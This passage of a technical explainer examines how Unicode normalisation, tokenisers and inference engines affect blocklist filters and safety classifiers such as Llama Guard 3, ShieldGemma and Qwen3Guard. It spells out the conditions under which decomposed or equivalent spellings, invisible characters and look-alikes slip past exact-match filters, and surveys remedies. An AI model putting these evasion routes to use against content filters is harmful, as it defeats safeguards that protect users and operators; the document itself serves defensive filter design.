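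The 44% drop for optional marks combines a 41% drop for Farsi with its optional vowel signs and a 49% drop for Chinese in Pinyin, its Latin spelling, with tone marks. But Pinyin without tone marks caused a 60% drop, so most of the Pinyin effect must come from replacing Chinese characters with Latin letters, and the tone marks may even have reduced it. The Farsi figure is therefore a better guide to the effect of the marks. Wrong accents in Italian, such as é for è, caused only a 10% drop, probably because they change few letters and both characters were common in the models' training data.

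The differences between tokenisers in that column also reveal little about NFC or NFD. The researchers trained the Llama 3.2 version three times from different random starting values, and its drops for optional marks were 44%, 54% and 56%. That spread is about as wide as most of the gaps in the column. For Unicode styling, the three drops were between 58% and 60%, so chance cannot explain XGLM's advantage there.

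Splitting words into unfamiliar pieces is only part of the problem. ByT5 gives each byte its own token, so a mark cannot break up a familiar token, yet its drop for optional marks was 44%, the same as the average. The researchers also converted the Gemma 2 version into a model that computes probabilities byte by byte. This reduced the drop for Unicode styling from 57% to 35%, but the drop for optional marks only fell from 43% to 38%, and accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 86% to 65%. Models seem to handle sequences that were rare in their training data badly, however the tokeniser splits them.

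Model size made little difference either. With the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters lost 57%, 59% and 60% on Unicode styling.

These are small base models answering quiz questions, not filters. A classifier may not need to read as precisely, since it only has to recognise the kind of request. None of the reported categories isolates the change from a composed letter to its decomposed equivalent. Qwen 3, Aya, TokenMonster and XGLM normalise the two spellings of schön to the same text before tokenising, so the model's answer cannot depend on which one it was given. For the other ten, *TokSuite* offers only the related evidence that unfamiliar marks can badly hurt performance.

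### What open safety classifiers inherit

A classifier trained from an existing language model normally keeps that model's tokeniser, because each learned vector belongs to a particular token number. The best-known open classifiers therefore probably tokenise a decomposed ö the same way their base models do.

Meta built Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1, and Google built the original ShieldGemma on Gemma 2. Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard on Qwen 3, and OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard on its open model gpt-oss. In *The African Language Tax*, a study of token counts in 20 African languages, Somide (2026) lists a single tokeniser for Llama 3.1 to 3.3 and notes that gpt-oss has the same text vocabulary as the tokeniser of OpenAI's recent closed models, including GPT-4o.

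Altıntaş and colleagues also ran their benchmark on released models, including some of these base models or close relatives.

| Classifier | Base model | Normalisation in the base tokeniser | Drop for optional marks | Drop for Unicode styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 47% | 47% |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 9B | None | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen 3 8B | NFC | 32% | 30% |
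| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | None | No figure | No figure |

The drops were measured on general-purpose models, not on the classifiers. They are mostly smaller than those of the billion-parameter models, probably because the released models were trained on far more varied data. On this evidence, Qwen3Guard should give the two spellings of schön identical scores if the software running it applies NFC. The other three classifiers receive different tokens for the two spellings, so their scores may differ.

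Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier meant to detect attempts to override a model's instructions. It is built on mDeBERTa, a multilingual Microsoft model with a SentencePiece tokeniser. SentencePiece stores a table of character replacements in the tokeniser file, and its default table follows NFKC with a few changes. With that table, Prompt Guard would treat the two spellings alike, but a developer can choose another table or none, so the operator has to check the file.

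For models published in Hugging Face's format, the operator can check the tokeniser's normalisation in a minute by opening the file tokenizer.json. Its "normalizer" entry specifies NFC, NFKC or another step, or is empty. An entry that only replaces spaces with another symbol, as in Gemma's tokeniser, does no Unicode normalisation. Later versions of a classifier may be built on a different base model, as Llama Guard 4 is, so the operator should repeat the check after every upgrade.

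Closed systems don't let outsiders see how they split a text into tokens. According to Somide, Anthropic and Google have not published the tokenisers of Claude and Gemini, and their counting services return only the number of tokens. An outsider can still submit both spellings of a word and compare the counts. If the counts differ, the service didn't make the spellings identical before counting. If they match, the test is inconclusive, because two different token sequences can have the same length. Either result applies only to the main model's tokeniser, and a provider's safety classifiers may use a different one.

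### When the inference engine skips a step

The normaliser declared in a tokeniser file takes effect only if the program running the model applies it. Hugging Face's tokenizers library does so before any other step. llama.cpp, which many people use to run open models on their own computers, has its own tokeniser code, and whether it applies the declared normaliser depends on the type of tokeniser.

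In OpenTransformer's copy, the BPE routine splits the text with the model's pattern and starts merging without normalising it first. This makes no difference for Llama 3, which specifies no normalisation, but Qwen 3 specifies NFC. Unless other software normalises the message first, a Qwen 3 model or Qwen3Guard classifier running on this code receives a decomposed "schön" as two pieces, "scho" and "U+0308 n", while the reference software would keep it as one. A team could test its classifier with Hugging Face's library, find that both spellings get the same score, and then deploy it on an engine that scores them differently.

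The code can also change where text is split. GPT-4o's original pattern, quoted in a comment in the file, keeps marks with their letters. The adapted version that the program runs accepts only letters, so it splits a decomposed schön after the o, as the Llama 3 pattern does. The pattern for Mistral's Tekken tokeniser was changed in the same way. According to another comment, at the start of the BPE code, its simplified Unicode handling "most likely does not work 100% correctly".

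The other routines do more. For Unigram tokenisers, the type that SentencePiece commonly produces, the code reads the replacement table stored with the model. At each position it finds the longest matching sequence in the table and substitutes the listed replacement. It does not change tokens that the model's developer defined by hand. For WordPiece tokenisers, the code calls a function whose name indicates that it applies NFD, then converts the text to lower case. If the function does apply NFD, both spellings of schön reach the vocabulary as the same six code points. An operator should test both spellings to confirm this, because they would remain different if the function handled only precomposed letters or dropped their marks.

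A missing normalisation step can affect the main model as well as the classifier, and so can a step that only one of them applies. Suppose a blocklist filter compares raw text, but the model behind it normalises text to NFC. The filter misses the decomposed form of schön, and the model's tokeniser then converts it to the usual composed form, so the model receives exactly the word the operator listed.

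### How many tokens does each spelling need?

Published token counts almost always cover only one normal form. Somide converted all text to NFC before counting, which is sensible for comparing languages but hides the effect of decomposition. The study also describes a comparison of NFC and NFD for Arabic script and for the Ge'ez script of Ethiopia and Eritrea. Somide warns that inconsistent forms could double the token count in scripts with many marks, but gives this as a reason for running the test rather than as a result.

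A doubling is unlikely in the Ge'ez and Arabic scripts. Ge'ez syllable characters have no canonical decompositions, so ordinary Amharic text is the same in NFC and NFD. In Arabic, only a few letters decompose, and the vowel signs are separate characters in both forms. Vietnamese, Yoruba and Korean would be better languages to test.

Brahma, Karthika and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, counted tokens with and without a normalisation step, though not a Unicode one. Many Indian languages allow two spellings of a nasal sound before a consonant, and the researchers converted one into the other before training their tokenisers. With a BPE vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the average fell from 1.717 tokens per word to 1.664, or about 3%. The rule changed only 4.36% of the words in their test set, so token counts for those words can change by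 more than the average does.

For a tokeniser that works purely on bytes, the effect of decomposition can be calculated without an experiment. ByT5 uses one token per byte, so schön takes six tokens composed and seven decomposed, while 한 takes three composed and nine decomposed. Korean text can therefore take up to three times as many tokens when decomposed. If a classifier accepts only a fixed number of tokens and cuts off the rest, it may assess a much smaller part of a decomposed message than of the same message in NFC.

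## Can an equivalent spelling alone get a text past a filter?

It can, if the filter looks for exact matches and four conditions hold together:

1. The listed word has another canonically equivalent spelling.
2. The filter compares text without normalising it.
3. No earlier part of the system normalises the message.
4. The model still understands the word in its other spelling.

When conditions 1 to 3 hold, the filter will miss the word, because two different sequences of code points always fail an equality test. The miss matters only if condition 4 also holds, since a model is unlikely to give a harmful answer to a message it can't read. How easily all four conditions hold depends largely on the language of the blocklist.

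### How many spellings does a word have?

The number of equivalent spellings of a word is the product of the number of ways to store each letter. In schön, ö can be stored in two ways and every other letter in one, so the word has two spellings. Höhlenlöwe ("cave lion") has 2 × 2 = 4, because each ö can take either form independently.

Vietnamese letters often have two marks, which allows more ways to store them. In "Việt", only the ệ varies. It has a circumflex above and a dot below, and can be stored in five ways.

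| Code points for ệ | Contents | Normal form |
|---|---|---|
| U+1EC7 | ệ | NFC |
| U+1EB9 U+0302 | ẹ, circumflex | Neither |
| U+00EA U+0323 | ê, dot below | Neither |
| U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | e, dot below, circumflex | NFD |
| U+0065 U+0302 U+0323 | e, circumflex, dot below | Neither |

The tests for ICU4X, a Unicode software library, include the decomposition in the fourth row. The third row probably matters most in practice, because people produce that spelling just by typing. In Vietnamese the circumflex is part of the vowel and the dot is a tone mark, and the standard Windows keyboard layout stores tone marks separately. If an operator added the NFC and NFD forms of every word to the blocklist instead of normalising messages, the filter would still miss this spelling.

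The Korean syllable 한 has three spellings: the complete syllable, 하 followed by the final n, and three separate jamo. The second is easy to overlook. Debian's *NormalizationTest.txt*, a test file from a Haskell normalisation library, includes a syllable of this kind among cases the library's developers found missing from Unicode's own test suite. A syllable without a final consonant has two spellings, so 한국어 ("Korean language") has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 spellings. Ten syllables with final consonants have 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Listing that many variants of every entry is impractical, but normalisation reduces them all to one.

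Some marks also have duplicates. Unicode has a second acute accent (U+0341) and a second grave accent (U+0340), intended for tone languages and canonically equivalent to the ordinary ones. The é in "café" can therefore be spelled three ways, as a single character or as e followed by either acute accent. The Greek ό in καλός ("good") is a single character at U+03CC, but the Unicode Consortium's *Greek Extended* (2025), a chart of accented Greek letters, lists an equivalent character at U+1F79. This ό therefore has four spellings, including the two that use a separate accent.

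These totals include mixtures that hardly anyone would produce by accident. Software that decomposes text usually decomposes all of it, so ordinary users will probably only ever send a few of the 18 spellings of 한국어. Someone trying to avoid the filter can use any of the 18.

### Why most English words have only one

Unaccented English letters belong to ASCII, the 128 characters from U+0000 to U+007F, none of which decomposes into anything else. An unaccented English word can therefore have a second spelling only if some character outside ASCII is canonically equivalent to one of its letters.

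In Unicode, a singleton is a character that decomposes into one other character. The Unicode Character Database lists singletons in its composition exclusions file. The 2011 version, included in Perl's source code, lists 1,035. Nearly all are variants of Chinese characters, and only three map to ASCII.

| Singleton | Equivalent ASCII character |
|---|---|
| Kelvin sign (U+212A) | K (U+004B) |
| Greek question mark (U+037E) | Semicolon (U+003B) |
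| Greek varia, a free-standing accent (U+1FEF) | Grave accent (U+0060) |

Unicode's current charts confirm the three pairs. The Kelvin sign is in the Unicode Consortium's *Letterlike Symbols* (2025), the question mark is in the Consortium's *Greek and Coptic* (2025), and the varia is in the chart of accented Greek letters. The charts mark canonical equivalents with ≡ and compatibility equivalents with ≈. *Letterlike Symbols* has many other variants of English letters, but none has a ≡ mapping to an English letter. Some, such as the Planck constant ℎ and the information sign ℹ, have the weaker ≈, and others, such as the turned capital Ⅎ, have no mapping. NFC leaves those characters unchanged, and they are not equivalent spellings in the sense used here.

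So "window" has one spelling, "Kitchen" has two, and "KICK" in capitals has four. The capital K is only a small problem, because the lower-case form of the Kelvin sign is an ordinary k. A filter that converts text to lower case by Unicode's rules before comparing it will remove the difference, even if its developer never thought about normalisation. The other two characters are punctuation, so they affect only patterns that contain a semicolon or a grave accent. Some English words have accents, and "résumé" has 3 × 3 = 9 spellings, but an English blocklist will contain few such words.

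Condition 1 therefore fails for nearly every entry on an English list. It holds for every entry on a list of ordinary Korean words, much of a Vietnamese list, and the German or French entries that contain marks. It also holds for some Chinese words because of the singletons.

An operator who tests only English will find no equivalent spellings to worry about. Adding a mark, such as a diaeresis on a letter of "window", is a different problem, because normalisation won't remove the mark.

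### Does anything normalise the text first?

Condition 2 holds by default, because the usual ways of matching text don't normalise it unless a developer adds that step.

Condition 3 depends on the order of the components. A web application or message gateway that converts text to NFC before the filter runs protects even a filter that has no normalisation of its own. A tokeniser that does the same doesn't protect a blocklist filter that runs before it. The tokeniser also guarantees condition 4, since the model then receives the usual spelling.

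An early normaliser can also run before the text is in its final form. Web pages can represent a character by its number, written entirely in ASCII characters. The Unicode Consortium points out that a letter followed by a combining accent written this way already counts as normalised text. If a later component converts the number into the accent, the decomposed letter appears after the normaliser has finished.

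An operator can check conditions 2 and 3 by sending both spellings of schön through the system and recording what each component receives. Outsiders usually can't see enough of a commercial product to do this.

### Can the model still read the word?

Two experiments bear on condition 4, though neither of them used canonically equivalent spellings.

The software developer paultendo replaced letters with look-alikes, such as Cyrillic а for Latin a, and checked whether language models misread the text or left out clauses (*Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*). The test covered four models, eight kinds of substitution and three types of document, with more than 130 model calls. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted every altered text correctly in every run, even with 57% of the characters replaced.

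This is a small test. Four models, eight substitutions and three document types make 96 combinations, so if it covered them all, most had only one run. If half of the calls went to the two successful models, they gave about 65 answers, all correct, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4.5%. Only two of the four models had a perfect score, and paultendo, who publishes a tool for cleaning up look-alikes, is not a neutral party. Still, the result is hard to explain unless strong models can recover words from very unusual characters, at least in documents that give them plenty of context.

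Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, studied a different disruption. They left the text unchanged but split it into tokens in ways that never occurred in the models' training. For example, a tokeniser that normally represents "cat" as one token could also represent it as "c" and "at". The paper calls the usual token sequence "canonical", but this sense of the word is unrelated to canonical equivalence in Unicode.

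The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models, which are trained to respond to requests as well as to continue text. They used 20 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics. In one condition they split the usual tokens at random into smaller ones, and in the other they gave each character its own token. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

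| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models that normally scored higher also kept more of their score. These models are small by current standards, so the strongest systems would probably lose less. Individual losses varied widely around the averages. With random splits, Llama 3.1 lost 0.6 percentage points on one reading benchmark and 19.2 on another.

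Zheng and colleagues also found that a model can understand a text and still respond to it badly. Models without instruction tuning produced barely readable replies to text split into characters. One of them, asked for a recipe to serve to guests, answered with misspelt remarks about having guests at home. The researchers concluded that such models understand the request but treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and imitate them. Instruction tuning largely removes this behaviour. Nearly every AI system that a filter protects uses a tuned model, so the better results from tuned models are the relevant ones.

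A decomposed ö falls between the two experiments. Its base letter is an ordinary o, unlike a Cyrillic look-alike, but a rare code point follows it, whereas Zheng and colleagues added no characters. The added code point may matter more than the unusual splitting. In a comparison of tokenisers, Altıntaş and colleagues measured drops of 31% to 47% when they gave text with optional marks to released models of about this size. Their questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the drops are a reason not to treat the 93.4% as an estimate for decomposed text.

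Condition 4 almost certainly holds for a strong current model reading a German sentence with one decomposed word, which looks much easier than reading a document in which more than half the characters are look-alikes. The condition is less certain to hold for fully decomposed Korean, because every syllable changes and the model has no familiar words for context.

### Trained classifiers are a separate case

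The equality argument doesn't apply to a safety classifier, which may recognise a request in either spelling. None of these experiments compared a classifier's scores for composed and decomposed copies of the same text, so they can't show how often decomposition would move a message across the blocking threshold, or in which direction.

Zheng and colleagues' results give some cause for concern about small classifiers. Weaker models lost more, and all three models did worse when they had to answer at once than when they could write freely. Llama 3.1 kept 85.6% of its score on multiple-choice questions with random splits, against 90.3% on questions with short written answers. The researchers suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from its own normally tokenised words. A classifier that answers only "yes" or "no" doesn't get that benefit.

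A system's small classifier may therefore fail on an unusual spelling that its large model reads without difficulty. This is only an inference from experiments on other tasks, but an operator can easily test it. If the system normalises text before the classifier sees it, equivalent spellings become identical and can't cause this mismatch.

### Is decomposed text suspicious in itself?

Decomposed text is rare, so an operator might consider treating it as a warning sign. The best available figure for its rarity dates from 2009, when Mark Davis, a co-founder of the Unicode Consortium, reported on its mailing list that about 99.98% of the characters in web page content were definitely in NFC (Davis (2009), in *Re: NFC FAQ*). "Definitely" means the character has the quick-check value Yes, so the other 0.02% includes characters that might also have been in NFC.

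That percentage is a share of characters, not of pages or messages, and 82% of the NFC characters were ASCII, which is always in NFC. Roughly one in 900 of the non-ASCII characters was not definitely in NFC. Messages to an AI system may also differ from web pages, because users paste in text from other programs.

The figures vary by language. Kenneth Whistler, another participant in the discussion, suggested Vietnamese as a likely source of text that is in neither NFC nor NFD, because many people preferred to store its tone marks separately. Davis replied that he had thought the same until he looked at the data, in which 99.9% of characters in Vietnamese web pages were definitely in NFC. Bengali had the lowest proportion, with about 1.5% of its characters having the value No and 8.75% having Maybe.

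The Maybe characters in Bengali are probably mostly harmless, since the common vowel sign for a long a (U+09BE) is marked Maybe even when it is correctly stored. But the No characters can't occur in NFC. Many of them are probably precomposed letters such as U+09DF, which is on the list of composition exclusions, so NFC splits it in two. A filter for Bengali therefore sometimes has to normalise the composed spelling rather than the decomposed one. If the No characters were spread evenly, 78% of 100-character Bengali messages would contain at least one. A rule that blocked every message not in NFC would make the system nearly unusable in Bengali.

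Innocent decomposed text also tends to come in large amounts. In the same discussion, *RE: NFC FAQ* (Ewell, 2009) pointed out that text that started out in NFD, for example on a Mac, would contain far more than 0.02% of characters needing normalisation. A Mac user who pastes a single file name into a typed question produces a message in which only one word is decomposed, so even that pattern, which might seem more suspicious, can be innocent.

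Decomposed text can be strong statistical evidence that a message is hostile and still be a poor reason to block it. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is hostile, and that decomposed text appears in one in ten hostile messages and one in 1,000 innocent ones. Among a million messages, about 10 hostile and 1,000 innocent ones will then contain it. A message with decomposed text is about 100 times as likely to be hostile as the average message, yet a rule that blocks such messages would block about 99 innocent ones for every hostile one. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar wherever hostile messages are much rarer than messages from Mac users.

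Before normalising a message, an operator can still record that it contains decomposed text and use that alongside other evidence, such as one account repeatedly trying to send the same blocked word in different spellings. On whether a program should raise an error for unnormalised data, the Unicode Consortium advises comparing the text as if it were in NFC. For a filter, that means normalising the message and judging the words in it.

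## What does normalisation leave unchanged, and what does removing it cost?

NFC makes the two spellings of schön identical, but it doesn't remove added marks or invisible characters, or replace Cyrillic letters that look Latin. Developers often add stronger clean-up steps for these cases, but each step makes more strings match, including some words with different meanings.

The table compares five operations. "Yes" means that applying the operation to both the listed text and the variant makes them identical. NFKC_Casefold combines NFKC with case folding and a few deletions. Mark removal decomposes text and deletes its combining marks. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026; Unicode Technical Standard #39) defines the skeleton for finding strings that look alike.

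| Variation | Listed | Variant | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Mark removal | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent spelling | ö | o + U+0308 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Added mark | o | o + U+0308 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stroked letter | o, l | ø, ł | No | No | No | No | No |
| Full-width letter | o | ｏ (U+FF4F) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invisible character | schön | schön with U+200B inside | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
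| Look-alike | Latin o | Cyrillic о | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Why the operations differ

All five operations include canonical normalisation, so they all merge equivalent spellings. Only mark removal merges a letter that has an added mark with the bare letter, because the other four keep combining marks. The skeleton keeps them because it tests for resemblance, and an o with dots doesn't look like a plain o.

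Nothing in the table merges ø with o, or ł with l. Unicode gives ö a decomposition but treats the stroke in ø and ł as part of the letter, so there is no mark to delete. Mark removal turns the Polish city name Łódź into "Łodz", which still doesn't match a listed "Lodz". The skeleton replaces ø with an o and a combining slash, so it matches ø with an imitation made of those two characters, but not with a plain o. A developer can add rules such as ł → l, but that one will also merge the Polish łaska ("grace") with laska ("walking stick").

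Mark removal that starts with NFD leaves a full-width ｏ unchanged, as NFC does. Some programs start with NFKD instead, which converts it to a plain o. One example is the text-cleaning pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated text. The skeleton also starts with NFD, and it matches the full-width ｏ to a plain o only because its list of look-alikes includes that character.

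### NFKC and invisible characters

NFKC does not remove zero-width characters or replace look-alikes such as the Cyrillic о. A normalisation form can only replace characters that have a decomposition, and neither the zero-width space (U+200B) nor the Cyrillic о has one. Programmers sometimes say that NFKC handles both, probably because it converts full-width and mathematical letters, many of which look much like ordinary ones. The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* correctly uses a separate table to replace look-alikes and another step to delete zero-width characters.

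NFKC replaces a few characters that display as blank, rather than deleting them. The no-break space becomes an ordinary space, and the Hangul filler (U+3164) becomes another invisible filler (U+1160). A word split by either character therefore stays split after normalisation.

NFKC_Casefold, by contrast, deletes most invisible characters. According to the Unicode Consortium, a program first replaces each character with its entry in a table, then converts the result to NFC. The table combines compatibility mappings with case folding, and its entry is empty for every default-ignorable code point (one that software should normally not display). Suppose a message contains a full-width capital S, then c, h, U+200B, a capital O, U+0308 and n. The table changes the first letter to an ordinary s, removes U+200B and makes the O lower-case. NFC then combines the o with its dots, giving schön.

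NFKC_Casefold suits identifiers better than ordinary text. Case folding turns ß into ss, so Maße ("dimensions") and Masse ("mass") both become "masse". The set of default-ignorable code points can also change between Unicode versions. The Consortium guarantees a stable result only for strings of characters allowed in identifiers, so an operator who stores a case-folded blocklist should rebuild it after each Unicode update.

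Some invisible characters also affect how words look and what they mean. In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's example is a word that means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka looks unacceptable without its zero-width joiner (U+200D).

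The zero-width space also has a proper use. It marks where a line may break in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese text, which has no visible spaces between words. The pipeline for cleaning up scanned books in *Institutional Books* (2026) still removes it, because text-recognition software inserts it inconsistently. Removing it seems reasonable for a filter too, since the words look the same afterwards. But a filter that relies on it to separate Thai words has to split the text before deleting the character.

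*DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category. That category includes a few visible Arabic signs, such as the end-of-verse mark (U+06DD), and leaves out the invisible Hangul filler, which Unicode classes as a letter. The default-ignorable property is the better starting point for a filter, with exceptions for the joiners in languages that need them.

### Invisible characters in phishing email

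Microsoft (2026) reported in September on a phishing campaign that used invisible characters on a very large scale. The senders placed U+E0020, a character most software doesn't display, inside words such as "funding". It belongs to a block that Unicode originally intended for language tags. The recipient sees an ordinary word, but a program that searches for "funding" finds no match. NFC, NFKC and mark removal would leave the character in place, while NFKC_Casefold and the skeleton would delete it.

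Microsoft came across the campaign with a search rule meant to find hidden instructions to AI systems. The rule matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and stayed high on weekdays until mid-May, although they fell a good deal in between. When Microsoft's researchers examined a sample, they found that the senders were only splitting words that email filters might look for, and they found no hidden instructions.

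A filter that compared raw strings would have missed the split words in all of these emails. But other layers of Microsoft's protection, such as sender reputation and trained classifiers, flagged over 99% of the emails without needing to detect the invisible characters. ActiveCampaign, the mailing service that the senders used, told Microsoft that its own moderation gives the same result with and without such characters. The campaign is therefore good evidence that raw matching fails on emails that real senders produce by the million, but it doesn't show how often a complete filter fails.

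The campaign also didn't involve diacritics, and only part of Microsoft's advice applies to them. Microsoft recommends stripping invisible characters before matching, the same principle as normalising an ö. It also recommends treating tag characters as a strong warning sign, because they are rare in ordinary mail. Combining marks are part of ordinary spelling in many languages, so a filter can't treat them as a warning sign.

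Even tag characters have a legitimate use. The flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by invisible tags that spell out a region code. The first version of Microsoft's rule kept catching harmless emails that contained these emojis. If a program strips the tags, all three emojis become the same black flag.

### How mark removal works

To remove marks, a program converts the text to NFD, deletes every nonspacing mark, and converts the result to NFC. A nonspacing mark is a combining mark that takes up no width of its own, such as U+0308.

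| Step | German ö | Japanese が ("ga") | Korean 한 ("han") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text received | U+00F6 | U+304C | U+D55C |
| Convert to NFD | U+006F U+0308 | U+304B U+3099 | U+1112 U+1161 U+11AB |
| Delete nonspacing marks | U+006F | U+304B | U+1112 U+1161 U+11AB |
| Convert to NFC | U+006F (o) | U+304B (か, "ka") | U+D55C (한) |

The Korean column shows why the last step, NFC, is necessary. Deleting the marks doesn't affect the parts of a Korean syllable, because they are letters, not marks, but without NFC they would stay separate.

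Removing diacritics lets one filter entry cover many spellings. A listed "resume" matches "résumé", "resumé" and any version with marks that no language uses. It also helps with text from people who leave out accents because they are awkward to type on their keyboards. For an English blocklist, these benefits often outweigh the lost distinctions, since few English words differ only in their accents.

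### What other languages lose

In many languages, diacritics distinguish one word from another. Removing them often leaves another real word, so a reader or program cannot tell that anything is missing.

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| German | schön ("beautiful") | schon ("already") |
| Vietnamese | ma, má, mà, mả, mã, mạ ("ghost", "mother", "but", "tomb", "horse", "rice seedling") | ma |
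| Japanese | ガラス ("glass") | カラス ("crow") |
| Russian | мой ("my") | мои ("my", with a plural noun) |
| Thai | ที่นี่ ("here") | ทน ("endure") |
| Hebrew with vowel points | סֵפֶר ("book"), סַפָּר ("barber") | ספר |
| Arabic | سأل ("asked") | سال ("flowed") |
| Hindi | कुल ("total") | कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") |

Vietnamese loses the most of any language written in the Latin alphabet. It has six tones, five of which need a mark, and it also uses marks to distinguish the vowels a, ă and â. Mark removal reduces all 18 combinations to a plain a. The result also differs from the unmarked Vietnamese that people type in a hurry. They write d for đ, but mark removal leaves đ unchanged because it is another stroked letter without a decomposition.

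In Japanese, two small strokes turn the sound "ka" into "ga" and "ha" into "ba", and Unicode treats those strokes as a combining mark. Developers who test mark removal on European text may not expect it to change Japanese, since が looks like one letter and is normally stored as one code point.

Thai writes some vowels above or below the consonant and others beside it. Only those above or below are nonspacing marks, so mark removal deletes them and the tone marks but keeps the other vowels. The result also depends on whether the program first applies NFD or NFKD. With NFD, น้ำ ("water") becomes นำ ("to lead"). NFKD splits the last vowel into a mark and a letter, so the word becomes นา ("rice field").

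Removing marks does less damage in Hebrew, because writers usually leave out the vowel points. ספר is the ordinary spelling of both "book" and "barber", and removing the points helps a filter match pointed text with unpointed text. Everyday Arabic also leaves out most vowel signs, but the normal spelling of many words includes a sign called the hamza, and several letters that carry it decompose into a base letter and a mark. Mark removal therefore changes ordinary Arabic as well as fully vowelled text. It doesn't affect the dots that distinguish letters such as ب and ت, because they aren't marks in Unicode.

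Removing nonspacing marks from text in Hindi and other languages of India deletes some vowels and leaves others. It deletes the Hindi sign for a short u, which is a nonspacing mark, but leaves the sign for a long a, which takes up its own width. It also deletes the virama, a sign that suppresses a consonant's built-in vowel and often joins that consonant to the next. Removing all combining marks, not just the nonspacing ones, would delete nearly every written vowel after a consonant.

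A trained model may cope with such losses better than a blocklist, which doesn't use context. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose among fixed options, tested messages without accents only in Portuguese and found no detectable loss of accuracy in a model called Jev. Portuguese speakers often omit accents in messages, so Jev had probably learned from plenty of such text, and it could use the rest of the sentence to tell país ("country") from pais ("parents"). Nobody normally writes Thai or Hindi without these vowels, so the result is weak evidence about those languages.

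### How mark removal causes false alarms and misses

Suppose an operator wants to block schön and allow schon. The outcome depends on whether the filter removes marks from the messages, the blocklist or both.

| Marks removed from | Entry the filter uses | Message contains "schön" | Message contains "schon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | schön | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Messages only | schön | Misses it | Allows it |
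| Blocklist only | schon | Misses it | Blocks it by mistake |
| Both | schon | Blocks it | Blocks it by mistake |

The second row shows an easy mistake to make. A developer adds mark removal to the code that receives messages but forgets to apply it to the list, so no entry with an accent can match. If the test set contains only English words, every test still passes.

Treating both sides alike, as in the last row, prevents these misses but blocks one of the most common words in German. An operator who gets complaints may delete the entry, and the filter will then allow schön in every spelling. In Vietnamese, the same problem affects a large part of the list, because one unmarked syllable can stand for half a dozen or more words.

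### Limiting the damage

A simple precaution is to remove marks only from Latin letters. The program converts the text to NFD and checks which letter each mark belongs to, because many marks, including U+0308, are not tied to a particular script. This rule protects Japanese, Thai, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Russian, and still removes an unexpected diaeresis from "window". It does not protect German or Vietnamese, which use Latin letters.

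A developer can keep the marks that a language normally uses, such as those in the German ä, ö and ü, and delete others. The filter then has to identify the language of each message, which is hard when a message has only three or four words or mixes two languages. A German filter that keeps every ö also can't remove dots that someone has added to an o.

Another approach is to make two copies of each message and match both. The filter compares the NFC copy with the list as the operator wrote it, and a stripped copy with a stripped version of the list. Here is how that works for the entry schön:

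| Message contains | NFC copy matches "schön" | Stripped copy matches "schon" |
|---|---|---|
| schön, in either spelling | Yes | Yes |
| schőn, with the Hungarian letter ő | No | Yes |
| schon | No | Yes |

Having two copies prevents the misses that come from stripping only one side. False alarms remain if the filter blocks a message whenever either copy matches, because schon still matches in the stripped copy. But the operator can tell whether the message contains the listed word, which matches in the NFC copy, or something that resembles it, which matches only in the stripped copy.

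The filter can block the first kind of match and send the second for review by a person or a safety classifier that reads the original message. Either can usually tell from the sentence whether "schőn" is a typing error for the listed word, and will not confuse "schon" with it.

Review takes time, however, and common words can produce too many matches to review. If a service received 100,000 German messages a day and 5% of them contained schon, the stripped entry for schön would send 5,000 messages to review every day. The operator can avoid most of that by checking the stripped list against a dictionary. The stripped form of Höhlenlöwe ("cave lion") is "Hohlenlowe", which is not a German word, so a match is strong evidence that someone meant the listed word. The stripped form of schön is an ordinary word, so the operator should leave it out of the stripped list or accept the extra work.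 This check helps less in Vietnamese, where most stripped syllables are also words. A Vietnamese filter has to match longer phrases or rely on a classifier.

People who clean text for other purposes have arrived at similar designs. *Institutional Books* keeps a lightly normalised text for readers, using NFC and leaving all visible accents intact. It also makes a more heavily altered version, using NFKC among other changes, only to check whether two passages are the same, and never stores that version. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on text collections for language research, adopts NFKC even though it can destroy distinctions, but suggests recording each word's original form beside the normalised one.

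The documentation of translit, a text-cleaning library, applies the same idea to filters for language models. It recommends checking a cleaned copy against the policy and leaving the prompt itself unchanged, since a multilingual model handles the original script better than any substitute. It also warns against decomposing text and then deleting everything outside ASCII, a cruder method that some software uses in place of mark removal. This turns "é" into "e" as intended, but it reduces the Russian greeting "Привет мир" ("hello world") to a single space, so a blocklist filter would find no matches in any Russian message.

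### Comparing strings by their skeletons

None of these methods helps with a Cyrillic о in place of a Latin one. For that, the Unicode Consortium defines the skeleton, which a program produces in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete all default-ignorable code points.
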